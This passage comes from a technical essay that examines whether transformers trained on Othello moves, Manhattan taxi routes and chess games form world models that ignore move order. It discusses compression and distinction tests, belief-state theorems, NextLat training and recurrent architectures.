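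3. Give the model t followed by the same continuation, and check that every move again has a probability above ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 30 continuations. The pair fails if even one move in one of them is at or below ε.
5. Average the results over 1,000 samples.

For the six-move pair from the first section, let s be f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 b3 and t be f5 d6 c4 d3 c3 b3. Black then has the same eight legal moves in both games: b2, b4, c2, c5, c6, c7, d2 and d7. After either history, a perfect predictor of random games gives each of these moves a probability of 12.5%. It also splits the probability equally among the legal moves at every later step, so the pair passes.

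Suppose that the model tracks the captures correctly after s, but after t it misses that b3 captured c4. It then predicts moves after t as if c4 were still black. The move b4 needs a white disc on c4 to capture, so the model might give b4 a probability of 12.5% after s and only 0.5% after t. The pair then fails if any sampled continuation begins with b4. On average, one in eight does, so 30 samples would catch the error about 98% of the time. If the probability of b4 after t were 2% instead, the model would still accept b4, and that move would not fail the pair.

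Once the researchers have chosen the board, the test doesn't use the rules, so a model that accepts the same illegal moves after both histories passes. The check also runs only from s to t and can miss disagreements over moves that the model rarely plays, so the score is an upper limit on the model's consistency.

### The distinction test

A model could pass the compression test by treating all histories alike, so Vafa and colleagues pair it with a test on histories that reach different positions:

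1. From the simulated games, pick two different positions reached after the same number of moves, with a history for each.
2. Sample 30 legal continuations from the first position, and cut each one off at the first move that is illegal from the second. These approximate the true boundary.
3. Compute recall as the share of these that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
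4. Let the model continue 30 times from the first history, and cut each continuation off at the first move that it rejects after the second. These approximate the model's boundary.
5. Compute precision as the share of these that are legal from the first position and illegal from the second, then average both scores over many pairs.

### Results for Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had released, with an untrained network for comparison.

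| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game network scores close to perfect on all three measures. The tournament network does no better than the untrained one on compression. It captures some information about the board, since about two thirds of the distinctions it makes between positions are real, but it misses nearly three quarters of the distinctions it should make.

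A second experiment tested whether these scores predict anything about play. The researchers let each network play on, but at each step they had a fixed chance of replacing its move with another legal one. In one version they picked the replacement at random, and in the other they used the legal move the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of games in which the network's own moves were all legal.

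| Network and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tournament, lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random games, random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random games, lowest-ranked | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

At a rate of 1% per move, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one detour. A third of the tournament network's games ended in an illegal move at that rate, or roughly three in four of the games with a detour. Without detours, the same network played only legal games, even though Li and colleagues found its top-ranked move illegal 5.17% of the time on tournament games it had not seen. The network seems to be reliable mainly in games where it chooses the moves.

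In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa suggests that a network learns more about the rules from random play because random games include the bad moves that champions avoid. Tournament games give a network little evidence for telling a terrible legal move from an illegal one.

Li and colleagues had already reported illegal-move rates and probe errors at least five times as high for the tournament network as for the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore also go too far in writing that the two networks score about the same on earlier measures. Their new tests showed that little of the tournament network's competence carries over to another path to the same position.

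### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Street navigation is a clearer example because the older measures look excellent there. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a list of directions and an end mark. The rules depend only on the current intersection and the destination, so this pair corresponds to the position in a game.

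The researchers trained transformers on three sets of routes, without giving any of the models a map. The first set contained the shortest path for each ride, the second contained the shortest paths after adding random traffic delays, and the third contained about 91 million random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
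|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Given new pairs of origin and destination, the models also produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

The random-walk model is the best evidence for the view that the path survives. A linear probe on its last layer finds the current intersection 99% of the time, and the model separates different positions almost perfectly. Yet when two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, in half the cases the model accepts a continuation after one route and rejects it after the other. The route therefore still affects the predictions, even though the location is in the hidden state. However, the compared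 routes differ much more than two orders of the same Othello moves do. The researchers built them by walking backwards at random from the chosen intersection for an equal number of steps, so the two routes can start in different parts of the city.

When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the random-walk model scored 100% on compression, but with full-length continuations it scored 50%. Part of this drop is expected, because longer continuations give the model's predictions for the two routes more chances to differ, and a single difference fails the pair. The two routes may also leave differences that show up only several turns later. The scores can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case a one-step test would have found no failures in this model.

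To understand the errors, the researchers tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets, then follows the routes one at a time. It adds the real street if a turn is legal and otherwise adds a false street in that direction, choosing the endpoint that allows as many of the following turns as possible. Each intersection may have at most one street leaving in each direction, and in the main version no street may span more than half a mile.

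The map for the random-walk model contains streets that run in impossible directions and cross over others. To test whether occasional slips could explain this, the researchers corrupted the same share of correct routes by relabelling a turn at random. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors don't look like random slips added to a correct map. However, the maps depend on the drawing algorithm's choices, and the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the model's 6,400 routes at all.

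A 1% chance of a random detour at each turn reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the shortest-path model and from 96% to 52% for the one trained with delays. The experiment replaced individual turns and left every street open, although MIT's account describes it as closing 1% of the streets. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. It therefore navigated quite robustly with a compression score of 0.50.

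### What the scores imply about hidden states

Both tests use only the model's probabilities, not its hidden states, and measure only the loose form of output invariance. The move-copying network from the first section would score 1.00 on every measure if its last stage replayed the game, even though its hidden state keeps every move.

The random-game network's 0.98 therefore doesn't show that its hidden state contains no traces of the path. Traces such as the record of the latest flips, which Nanda and colleagues found, can be present without affecting which moves the network accepts.

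A failure is more informative, because identical hidden states at the last layer would give identical predictions. Transposing histories still reach the same position when the same moves are added to both. If the model then accepts a move in one case and rejects it in the other, its two last-layer hidden states must differ in a way that affects the final classifier's output. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues already guarantees some difference, but a failed pair shows one large enough to move a probability across ε. The tournament network's score is thus evidence against history invariance at the last layer, in the useful, approximate sense. It doesn't identify the trace, which could be the order of two moves or a disc that the network represented incorrectly after one of the histories.

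### The threshold and the thirty samples

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that the choice of ε is ad hoc. The choice affects the two Othello networks very differently. In random games all legal moves are equally likely, and with 60 playable squares each has a probability of at least 1/60, or about 0.017. A well-trained network therefore gives legal moves probabilities above 0.01 and illegal moves probabilities close to zero, so small changes in these probabilities between histories rarely matter.

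Tournament players almost never choose some legal moves, so a network trained on their games may give those moves a probability close to 1%. A pair of histories then fails the test if the probability of such a move drops from 1.1% after one history to 0.9% after the other. Two networks influenced equally little by the path could therefore get very different scores, one high and the other zero. Even a perfect predictor might fail on tournament games if players' choices depend on how they reached the position.

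Vafa and colleagues varied ε for the taxi models, though they report no such check for Othello. The random-walk model's scores were:

| ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold the model accepts nearly everything, so it looks consistent but no longer separates positions. The researchers conclude that no threshold solves the problem. None gives three perfect scores, but at 0.0001 the model passes 79% of pairs and still separates positions almost perfectly, which is much better than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The shortest-path models don't benefit in the same way, because their distinction scores stay below 0.5 at every threshold. When acceptance was based on the model's highest-ranked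 turns instead, the random-walk model still did better than the others but remained imperfect.

More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a transformer trained only to predict the next token reached 0.65 on a similar compression measure after six passes over the random walks instead of one.

The compression test is very strict because a single mismatch fails a pair. After six moves, an Othello game has up to 54 left, so 30 continuations involve about 1,620 checks. If mismatches occurred independently at a rate d, a pair would pass with probability (1 − d)¹⁶²⁰. A network with mismatches on one check in 300 would pass fewer than 1% of pairs, and its score would round to zero. The random-game network's score of 0.98 is impressive because it would require a rate of about one in 80,000. These figures are rough, since real mismatches probably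 cluster in difficult positions. But they show that a score of 0.00 can come from a network whose accepted moves almost always agree, as well as from one that treats every history as unrelated to the others.

A graded score would tell these cases apart. *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, by Laufer and Kleinberg, proposes one based on how much a model's behaviour diverges between histories. For a model to follow the rules to a given degree, the divergence must be small whenever two histories lead to the same state. When they lead to different states, it must be large enough on the continuations that the rules treat differently.

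### Which Othello boards the test reaches

The compression test uses only boards that recur within 1,000 random games, and boards stop recurring early in the game. Counts in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) can be used to estimate how early. *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) gives the number of positions reachable after each ply, which is one player's move. *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) gives the number of histories (Reversi is an older name for Othello). A third OEIS entry, *Number of Othello positions with unique realization*, counts the positions with only one history. Subtracting these from all reachable positions leaves those that different move orders can reach.

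The last column below estimates how many of these positions 1,000 random games would reach by at least two different move orders. The estimate assumes that all histories of the same length are equally likely, which is only roughly true.

| Moves played | Histories | Positions | Positions with several histories | Expected in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 244 | 236 | 8 | 8 |
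| 5 | 1,396 | 1,288 | 96 | 28 |
| 6 | 8,200 | 7,092 | 932 | 17 |
| 7 | 55,092 | 42,614 | 9,270 | 5 |
| 8 | 390,216 | 269,352 | 77,972 | 1 |

After five moves, for example, a given history occurs 0.72 times on average in 1,000 games and has a 51% chance of occurring at least once. Two histories of the same position both occur about 26% of the time, so both should appear for 25 of the 96 positions. A few positions have more than two histories, which raises the total to about 28.

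The whole batch thus yields only about 60 usable boards. About three quarters of them arise after five or six moves, and hardly any after the eighth. If the researchers drew all 1,000 samples from one batch of games, they reused these boards many times. The uncertainty in the score of 0.98 would then be about 0.02, but the standard error they report rounds to 0.00.

The average five-move history appears about 14,000 times in the random-game network's 20 million training games, so the network could have learned the replies to each one separately. That wouldn't be enough to pass, because the test continues to the end of the game. More than 24 million histories are possible by the tenth move, so the average one appears less than once in the training games. To pass, the network must therefore handle unfamiliar games consistently after two different openings. Passing is good evidence that the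 order of the first few moves has little effect on which moves the network accepts later.

The test gives almost no evidence about histories that differ for longer and reach the same position only at move 20 or 40. By then, many discs may have been flipped at different times in the two games, and one game may include a pass that the other lacks. Garg found that the random-game network is less accurate directly after a pass, so late transpositions could well be harder for it. Sampling more random games would barely help, because the number of possible positions grows so quickly.

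The boards also come from random games, which puts the tournament network at a disadvantage because strong players avoid many of these openings. Its failures may partly reflect unfamiliar positions, where its predictions are poor after any history, rather than sensitivity to move order. Testing it on transpositions that occur in tournament play would help to separate the two explanations.

Evidence from chess suggests that familiarity matters a lot. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and had each one play Black against opponents that tried to provoke an illegal move. Their test needs no acceptance threshold because it uses only the move the model plays. Against an opponent moving at random, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of games that began with openings from its training data and 50% of games that began with random openings of 30 moves per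 side. The strongest opponent, which chose the legal move most likely to produce an illegal reply, succeeded in about 38% of games from familiar openings and 86% from random ones.

These results also complicate the claim that random games teach the rules better. A chess model trained in the same way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of its games against the random opponent, which started from openings in its training data. That is a higher rate than the human-game model's, even from unfamiliar openings, although the two tests used different starting positions. Balogh and Jelasity also tried the lowest-ranked detours, which Vafa and colleagues had used and called "adversarial", and found them about as effective as random moves. The random-game Othello network's near-perfect scores under those detours are therefore weaker evidence than the label implies.

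## The view that training never asks for a path-free state

According to a third view, ordinary training doesn't push a transformer to discard the path that led to the current position, even though the path has no obvious use once the network can work out the position. A transformer can access every earlier move each time it makes a prediction, so it never has to condense the game into one summary. Its hidden state may therefore hold more than the position, or less, without making its predictions less accurate.

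### Rereading instead of remembering

A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the latest move, so it can't recover anything about the board that the previous state omitted. A transformer can look back at earlier moves, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* argues that this removes any inherent pressure to compress the past.

The design also makes it hard to update a board step by step. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer that derived each board from the previous one would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. When a layer draws on earlier moves, it can use only the output of the layer below. Suppose the board after move 19 is complete only after the sixth layer. The seventh layer can use it to work out the board after move 20, and the eighth can use that for move 21, but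 no layer is left for move 22. The network therefore has to work out most of each board afresh, using unfinished results from earlier moves.

Training also constrains the last hidden state only loosely. The final classifier produces 60 scores, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities, so perfect predictions fix that state in at most 59 of its 512 dimensions. Traces of the path could remain in the other dimensions indefinitely.

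None of this shows that such traces exist or are large. Most late-game histories are new to the network, and it can handle them better if it reuses the same calculations after different move orders. The random-game network's compression score of 0.98 suggests it does this quite well, at least after short openings.

### What perfect prediction leaves open

In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove that next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state. A vector is a belief state if some procedure can use it, without the original tokens, to sample the rest of the sequence with the correct probabilities. They construct a perfect next-token predictor whose last hidden state isn't a belief state.

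Their example has only two sequences, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely.

| Tokens read | Hidden state | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | A or B, equally likely |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| A, C | (1, −1) | A |
| B, C | (1, 1) | B |

Every prediction is correct, but the hidden state after the first letter is the same for A and B, so it can't determine how the sequence ends. A transformer can still predict the last letter correctly because after reading C it can attend to the first letter. A recurrent network couldn't do this, because the same state followed by the same letter would always produce the same next state.

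This hidden state has lost information that the future depends on, so it lacks both sufficiency and a closed update. In the simplified Connect Four from earlier sections, a transformer could in principle recount the discs in each column at every move and keep only a list of full columns at the last layer. Columns are so rarely full that the last hidden state would be the same in nearly every position. The network would still get perfect scores on the compression and distinction tests, because its predictions would always be right.

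Hu and colleagues' theorem has two limits. First, they wrote down their predictor by hand, so the proof shows that such a solution exists, not that training finds it. Second, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the vectors after A and B would almost certainly differ at least slightly in a real transformer. Since Hu and colleagues allow any procedure for sampling the future, however complicated, even a minute difference would make the vector a belief state. The result matters in practice only if we also ask whether a simple procedure could use that difference.

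The theorem concerns only the vector that enters the final classifier. Shai and colleagues found complete belief states in a transformer when they joined the hidden states of all its layers. Hu and colleagues describe this joined representation as non-compact. The two results are consistent because a network's last layer may lack information that its earlier layers contain.

Predicting several tokens at once doesn't solve this problem either. Hu and colleagues use four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the next letter repeats and S means that it changes. After either D or S, the second and third tokens are each equally likely to be A or B. A model that predicts each of these tokens separately can therefore give D and S the same hidden state and still assign the correct probabilities, even though it has lost the information about which pairs of letters go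 together.

Their remedy adds a second transformer that reads the end of a sequence backwards, while the first reads the beginning. The model uses both hidden states to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. If both predictions are perfect, the forward hidden state must be a belief state, because one can use it to sample the future tokens in reverse order, starting with the last.

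Hu and colleagues tested the new model on a search puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and only one reaches the goal. An ordinary transformer learned to follow a path but chose the first step at random, so with five paths it succeeded at most a fifth of the time. The new model solved all three versions. The ordinary transformer failed because next-token training did not teach it information it needed to predict even the next token. This is a different problem from a model predicting perfectly without a belief state.

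### Adding a closed update

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* introduces NextLat, a training method that encourages a closed update. A small helper network predicts the transformer's next last-layer hidden state from the current one and the next token. The training loss penalises the distance between the predicted and actual vectors, and differences between the token probabilities they produce. After training, the transformer can work without the helper.

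The method rests on a theorem that two conditions together force the hidden state to be a belief state. First, the hidden state must give the correct probabilities for the next token. Second, the hidden state must have a closed update. In the notation used earlier, let f turn a hidden state into probabilities and let u be the update. The probability that moves a, b and c follow a history with hidden state z is then

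f(z)(a) × f(u(z, a))(b) × f(u(u(z, a), b))(c).

The first factor is the probability of a. The update then gives the hidden state after a, which gives the probability of b, and so on. Every factor depends only on z and the moves, so z determines the probability of any continuation.

The formal proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. Before the last token, only one prediction remains, and the first condition makes it correct. At any earlier point, if the hidden state after the next token is enough to predict everything that follows, the current hidden state is too, because it determines the probability of each next token and the hidden state that token leads to. The ACA and BCB example violates the second condition because the same state followed by C leads to two different states.

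The theorem guarantees sufficiency but not history invariance. A belief state must contain enough information to predict the future, but it can also contain more. For example, the move-copying network from the first section can meet both conditions of the theorem while keeping every move.

The paper nevertheless describes belief states as compressed or compact. Any such compression has to come from something other than the theorem, such as the limited capacity of the helper network. In the taxi experiments, the width of the hidden state doesn't force compression. Recording 100 turns in eight possible directions takes 300 bits, and the origin and destination add about 25, so a hidden state of 384 numbers has ample room for the whole route.

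With a closed update, if two histories produce the same hidden state, they will continue to do so after the same further moves. The network therefore can't drop a detail about the path and recover it later from earlier moves, but it can carry the detail forward for the rest of the game.

### Mechanisms inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT provides some evidence about what ordinary training produces. Researchers have described three mechanisms in the version trained on random games, with different implications for the move history.

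Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their decision trees leave out circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones. The previous-colour circuit is a proposed mechanism of this kind. Many of the network's attention heads attend mainly to the current player's moves or mainly to the opponent's. The weight they give each earlier move hardly varies from game to game and usually falls with distance. The heads copy the colours recorded for each square at these moves, with an especially strong signal where a disc has just flipped. The result is roughly a weighted average of the square's recent colours, which the feed-forward network then adjusts for the latest move.

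The two six-move games that end in b3 show why this average can depend on the path. Suppose, for illustration, that the previous move has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the one before that 1/8. When Black plays c3 first, c3 is black after moves 3, 4 and 5, so the evidence that it is black adds up to 7/8. When Black plays c4 first, c3 appears only at move 5, and the evidence adds up to 1/2. The totals for c4 are reversed. In both games the network should classify both discs as having been black before b3 turned them white, but the strength of the signals would show which disc came first.

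This mechanism therefore implies some dependence on the path, at least until later layers remove the difference. The size of the effect is uncertain. A probe read the colours of occupied squares from the attention layers' real output, and a simplified version of the circuit matched about 82% of them, so the network does something more complicated.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network records the latest flips. The circuit also suggests that attention heads at later moves can use this record to estimate colours. Each vector has to help with later predictions as well as the next one, so training may encourage the network to store some facts about the path.

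*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) argues that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. This is the best guess of an interim analysis, which doesn't rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. Singh and colleagues cite one of the rules: if a player has just played a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, a neuron in an early layer pushes the network towards assigning b4, c4 and d4 to that player.

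The rule is only approximate, because it checks whether b4 and c4 are occupied but not who owns them. If b4 already belonged to the player who moved, a4 captures nothing along that line, and other rules have to correct the error.

For two histories that end in the same move, this rule adds no trace of the path, because the position already shows which squares are occupied. If the last moves differ, different rules apply even when the resulting positions are the same. Errors are a more likely source of path dependence. Two move orders can cause different mistakes, and later corrections may succeed in one case and fail in the other. So the account implies that the network's errors can depend on the path, but it doesn't imply that a correctly computed board does.

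Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting the same moves as the rules. They switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a square legal. When that pattern made the square legal, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when a different pattern made it legal.

Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the final classifier to every layer to find the earliest one at which the top-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board was, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that made the legal moves possible.

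Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network could then use a shortcut, combining whether a square is empty with simple facts about its surroundings. The network's internal representation of the board still affects its predictions, because editing it after move 30 changed them as intended and cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use quick rules in early layers and refine the result with the board later.

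This finding doesn't imply dependence on the path. A shortcut based on whether a square is empty and which pieces surround it uses only facts about the position, so it gives the same answer for every move order that reaches that position. But the finding weakens the case that good predictions require a complete board. The probes become less accurate near the end of the game, and in a growing share of cases no layer yields a fully correct board. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network stops computing the full board because it has a shortcut, or needs the shortcut because it has difficulty computing the board.

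### Taxi routes under different training objectives

NextLat provides a test of whether encouraging a closed update also makes a model represent different paths to the same place more similarly. The paper trains 48-layer transformers for six passes over the random taxi routes of Vafa and colleagues. It compares four objectives: ordinary next-token prediction, NextLat, and two that add predictions of later tokens, one separately and the other as a joint sequence. On ordinary test routes, all four models rank a legal turn first every time.

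| Training objective | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours | Compression | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 85.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 95.0% | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.71 | 52.7 |

NextLat has the best compression score, but it scores only six percentage points higher than ordinary training. It fails on 29% of pairs even though its objective directly encourages a closed update. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't require different routes to lead to the same hidden state. But imperfect training or the strictness of the test may explain some of the failures.

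Effective rank estimates how many directions the hidden states occupy. The singular values of a matrix of hidden states measure how far the vectors extend in each direction. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). If the vectors extend equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is k.

A low rank is not evidence that the model has merged different histories, although the paper treats it as a sign of better compression. NextLat improves both the rank and the compression score, but predicting several tokens separately cuts the rank from 160.1 to 57.7, almost as far as NextLat does, and leaves the compression score at 0.64.

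The two measures can give different results because rank describes the whole collection of vectors, not the distance between particular pairs. A model could encode each route in a single number, which would give a rank of one without merging any routes. Another model could give each combination of intersection and destination a single vector, shared by all routes, but spread those vectors across all 384 dimensions. Its rank would be high even though it had merged every route it should.

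The comparison of ranks is also uneven because the researchers measured different parts of the models. They used the last layer's hidden states for ordinary training and NextLat, the output of the part that predicts the next token for the model that predicts tokens separately, and vectors from before a later attention step for the joint model. Some of the differences in rank may reflect where they took the measurements. Whether training on several tokens makes the vectors for equivalent histories more alike is a separate question, which requires comparing those vectors directly.

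A higher compression score doesn't reliably mean better performance on detours either. When random legal turns replace three quarters of the model's choices, a model trained to predict several tokens separately does as well as NextLat. The joint model does slightly better than the ordinarily trained model, even though its compression score is half as high. Models can evidently recover from unfamiliar turns without treating equivalent routes consistently over many steps.

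### Recurrent models and exact chess positions

A recurrent network computes each new state from only its previous state and the latest move, so it can't reread earlier moves. If rereading the past were the main obstacle to tracking a position, recurrent models should do better than transformers. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) compares the two on 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess.

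Their models are trained to output the full position after every move, rather than to predict the next move. The output includes the contents of all 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, en passant information and two move counters, and it counts as exact only if every part is correct. The experiment therefore measures how well each design tracks a position when trained directly to do so, and can't show what next-move training would produce.

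Walker and Lyons tested a transformer and three recurrent designs (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet). They used human games and random games, with the random games both at full length and cut to match the human games. The human games average 69 moves, counting each player's turn separately, and the full random games average 328. The table shows the percentage of exact answers at four approximate model sizes, in millions of parameters.

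| Test games | Model | 3 | 8 | 19 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Transformer | 26.7 | 74.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Human | SLiCE | 41.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Human | Mamba-3 | 52.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Human | Gated DeltaNet | 49.5 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Random, matched length | Transformer | 12.4 | 39.1 | 92.5 | 97.4 |
| Random, matched length | SLiCE | 19.4 | 74.7 | 94.4 | 96.6 |
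| Random, matched length | Mamba-3 | 26.5 | 81.6 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Random, matched length | Gated DeltaNet | 23.7 | 88.4 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| Random, full length | Transformer | 2.6 | 8.6 | 59.5 | 72.9 |
| Random, full length | SLiCE | 4.1 | 33.2 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| Random, full length | Mamba-3 | 5.7 | 33.3 | 68.8 | 81.1 |
| Random, full length | Gated DeltaNet | 5.1 | 36.2 | 56.9 | 61.2 |

At the two smaller sizes, every recurrent model beats the transformer on every set of games. At the larger sizes, the designs perform about equally well on human games, and their ranking varies on random games. The largest transformer beats SLiCE on games of matched length and Gated DeltaNet on full-length ones. Recurrence helps small models, but a large enough transformer can track positions about as well over ordinary game lengths.

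The kind of update also matters. Walker and Lyons tested simpler versions of the recurrent designs. On random games of matched length, Mamba-3 was 3 to 13 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor, Mamba-2, which has a less flexible update. Both models have a closed update, so a closed update isn't enough to ensure a correct one.

Recurrent models can also become less accurate in long games. Gated DeltaNet's largest version gives exact answers 87% of the time between moves 160 and 180 of the random games, but only 13% between moves 240 and 260. Many of its errors are in the move counters, which it gets right 66% of the time over the full games, compared with 87% for the board. By move 500, none of the four designs gives any exact answers. A recurrent model can carry an early mistake forward, so if it makes a mistake in only one of two games that reach the same position, its hidden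 states may differ.

A NextLat experiment gives more favourable evidence for recurrence over longer sequences. The task is to track how five items are arranged after a series of rearrangements, where many different sequences lead to the same arrangement. A two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 12 steps failed on sequences of 36. A helper network, trained alongside the transformer on targets the transformer supplied, was more than 95% accurate at 36 steps when it ran on its own as a recurrent network, repeatedly applying the update it had learned.

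A perfect recurrent model need not be history-invariant, and on the chess benchmark it cannot be, because one of the counters it must report is the current move number, which has no effect on which moves are legal. Suppose White opens with e4. In another game, both players first bring out a knight and return it, and White then plays e4. Both games have reached the same position, since the pawn move resets the clock for draws and makes the earlier positions impossible to repeat. But the correct move number is 1 in the first game and 3 in the second, so a model that answers correctly must have a different final hidden state for each game.

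## Whether the best possible prediction depends only on the position

The compression test treats it as a fault if move order has any effect on which moves a model accepts. That is fair only if the order doesn't help predict the next move. The right standard is the ideal predictor, which gives the true probability of each next move in the training data, given the whole history. If its predictions for the same position differ with the moves that led there, a model that had learned the data perfectly could fail the test. Whether they differ depends on what a position includes and on how the players choose their moves.

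### What counts as the same position

Two histories can produce the same board but different positions. In Othello, two histories with the same number of moves can leave the same discs but different players to move, because players sometimes pass. A test that matches only the discs would penalize a model for distinguishing the two positions.

Under the Laws of Chess of FIDE, the international chess federation, White moves first and the players then alternate without passing, so the number of moves played determines whose turn it is. The rules also depend on other facts that the board doesn't show. A player may castle, which moves the king and a rook together, only if neither piece has moved. A pawn may capture en passant, taking an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced one, but only on the very next turn. A player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side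 without a capture or a pawn move, or when a position occurs for the third time.

The two games below show how castling can make a carelessly designed test give misleading results. N, B and K stand for knight, bishop and king, and a move without a letter is a pawn move.

| Move | First game: White | First game: Black | Second game: White | Second game: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e4 | e5 | e4 | e5 |
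| 2 | Nf3 | Nc6 | Nf3 | Nc6 |
| 3 | Bc4 | Bc5 | Bc4 | Bc5 |
| 4 | Ng1 | Nb8 | Ke2 | Nb8 |
| 5 | Nf3 | Nc6 | Ke1 | Nc6 |

Both games end with the same pieces on the same squares, the same last move and White to play. In the first game, White can castle immediately. In the second, the king has moved and returned, so White can never castle. All the other legal moves are the same. A test that compares only boards would treat the games as equivalent and fail a model that correctly allows castling only in the first.

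En passant can cause the opposite mistake. The games e4 e6 d4 and d4 e6 e4 reach the same position, because no black pawn is close enough to capture either white pawn. But some notations record the square behind any pawn that has just advanced two squares, even if no capture is possible. A test that compares such records would wrongly treat these histories as different.

Repetition is harder to handle because it depends on earlier positions. Walker and Lyons leave it out of the chess state their models must output. The omission rarely affects which moves are legal, since a third occurrence of a position only allows a player to claim a draw, and the game doesn't end automatically until the fifth. Some chess websites end the game at the third, so the exact definition of a position depends on where the games come from. Repetition probably matters more for predicting moves, because a player who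 is winning has good reason to avoid a third occurrence.

In Go, the rules forbid a move that recreates the board from just before the opponent's last move, and some versions forbid recreating any earlier board. Under the stricter rule, the position has to include every earlier board that could still recur. Two move orders can pass through different boards and reach the same arrangement of stones, so the rule may forbid different moves much later in the two games. A Go model that stores these earlier boards in its hidden state is therefore tracking the position, even though the hidden state would seem to depend on the move order.

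### Legal moves and likely moves

Once we have defined the position correctly, it determines which moves are legal. It may not determine how likely each one is.

In random games, the best possible prediction depends only on the position, because all legal moves are equally likely. The ideal predictor is therefore output-invariant, and any difference between a model's predictions after two move histories that reach the same position is an error.

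Filtering the games can make the best possible prediction depend on more than the position. Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 moves from their random chess data. A game that has already lasted 140 moves is in the data only if it ends within the next ten, so from that point on, moves that lead to a quick finish are more common than in unfiltered play. The ideal next-move predictor for this data must therefore account for the number of moves played. The effect may not be negligible, since unfiltered random chess games are usually long.

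Human games are different because players vary. Suppose that the players come from several pools and that everyone chooses moves by looking only at the current position. Let πₖ(a | q) be the probability that players in pool k make move a in position q. The ideal probability of a after history h is

p*(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) πₖ(a | q(h)).

Here P(k | h) is the probability that the players belong to pool k, given the moves so far. It is proportional to how common the pool is, multiplied by the probability that its players would have made each of those moves. Two move orders pass through different intermediate positions, so the product can differ even when the final position is the same. The best possible prediction can therefore depend on the move order even if every player chooses moves based only on the current position.

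The networks that *MetaOthello* trained on two games at once had to infer from the moves which rules applied. Predicting moves in human games is a similar problem, except that the unknown is who is playing.

### Two pools of players

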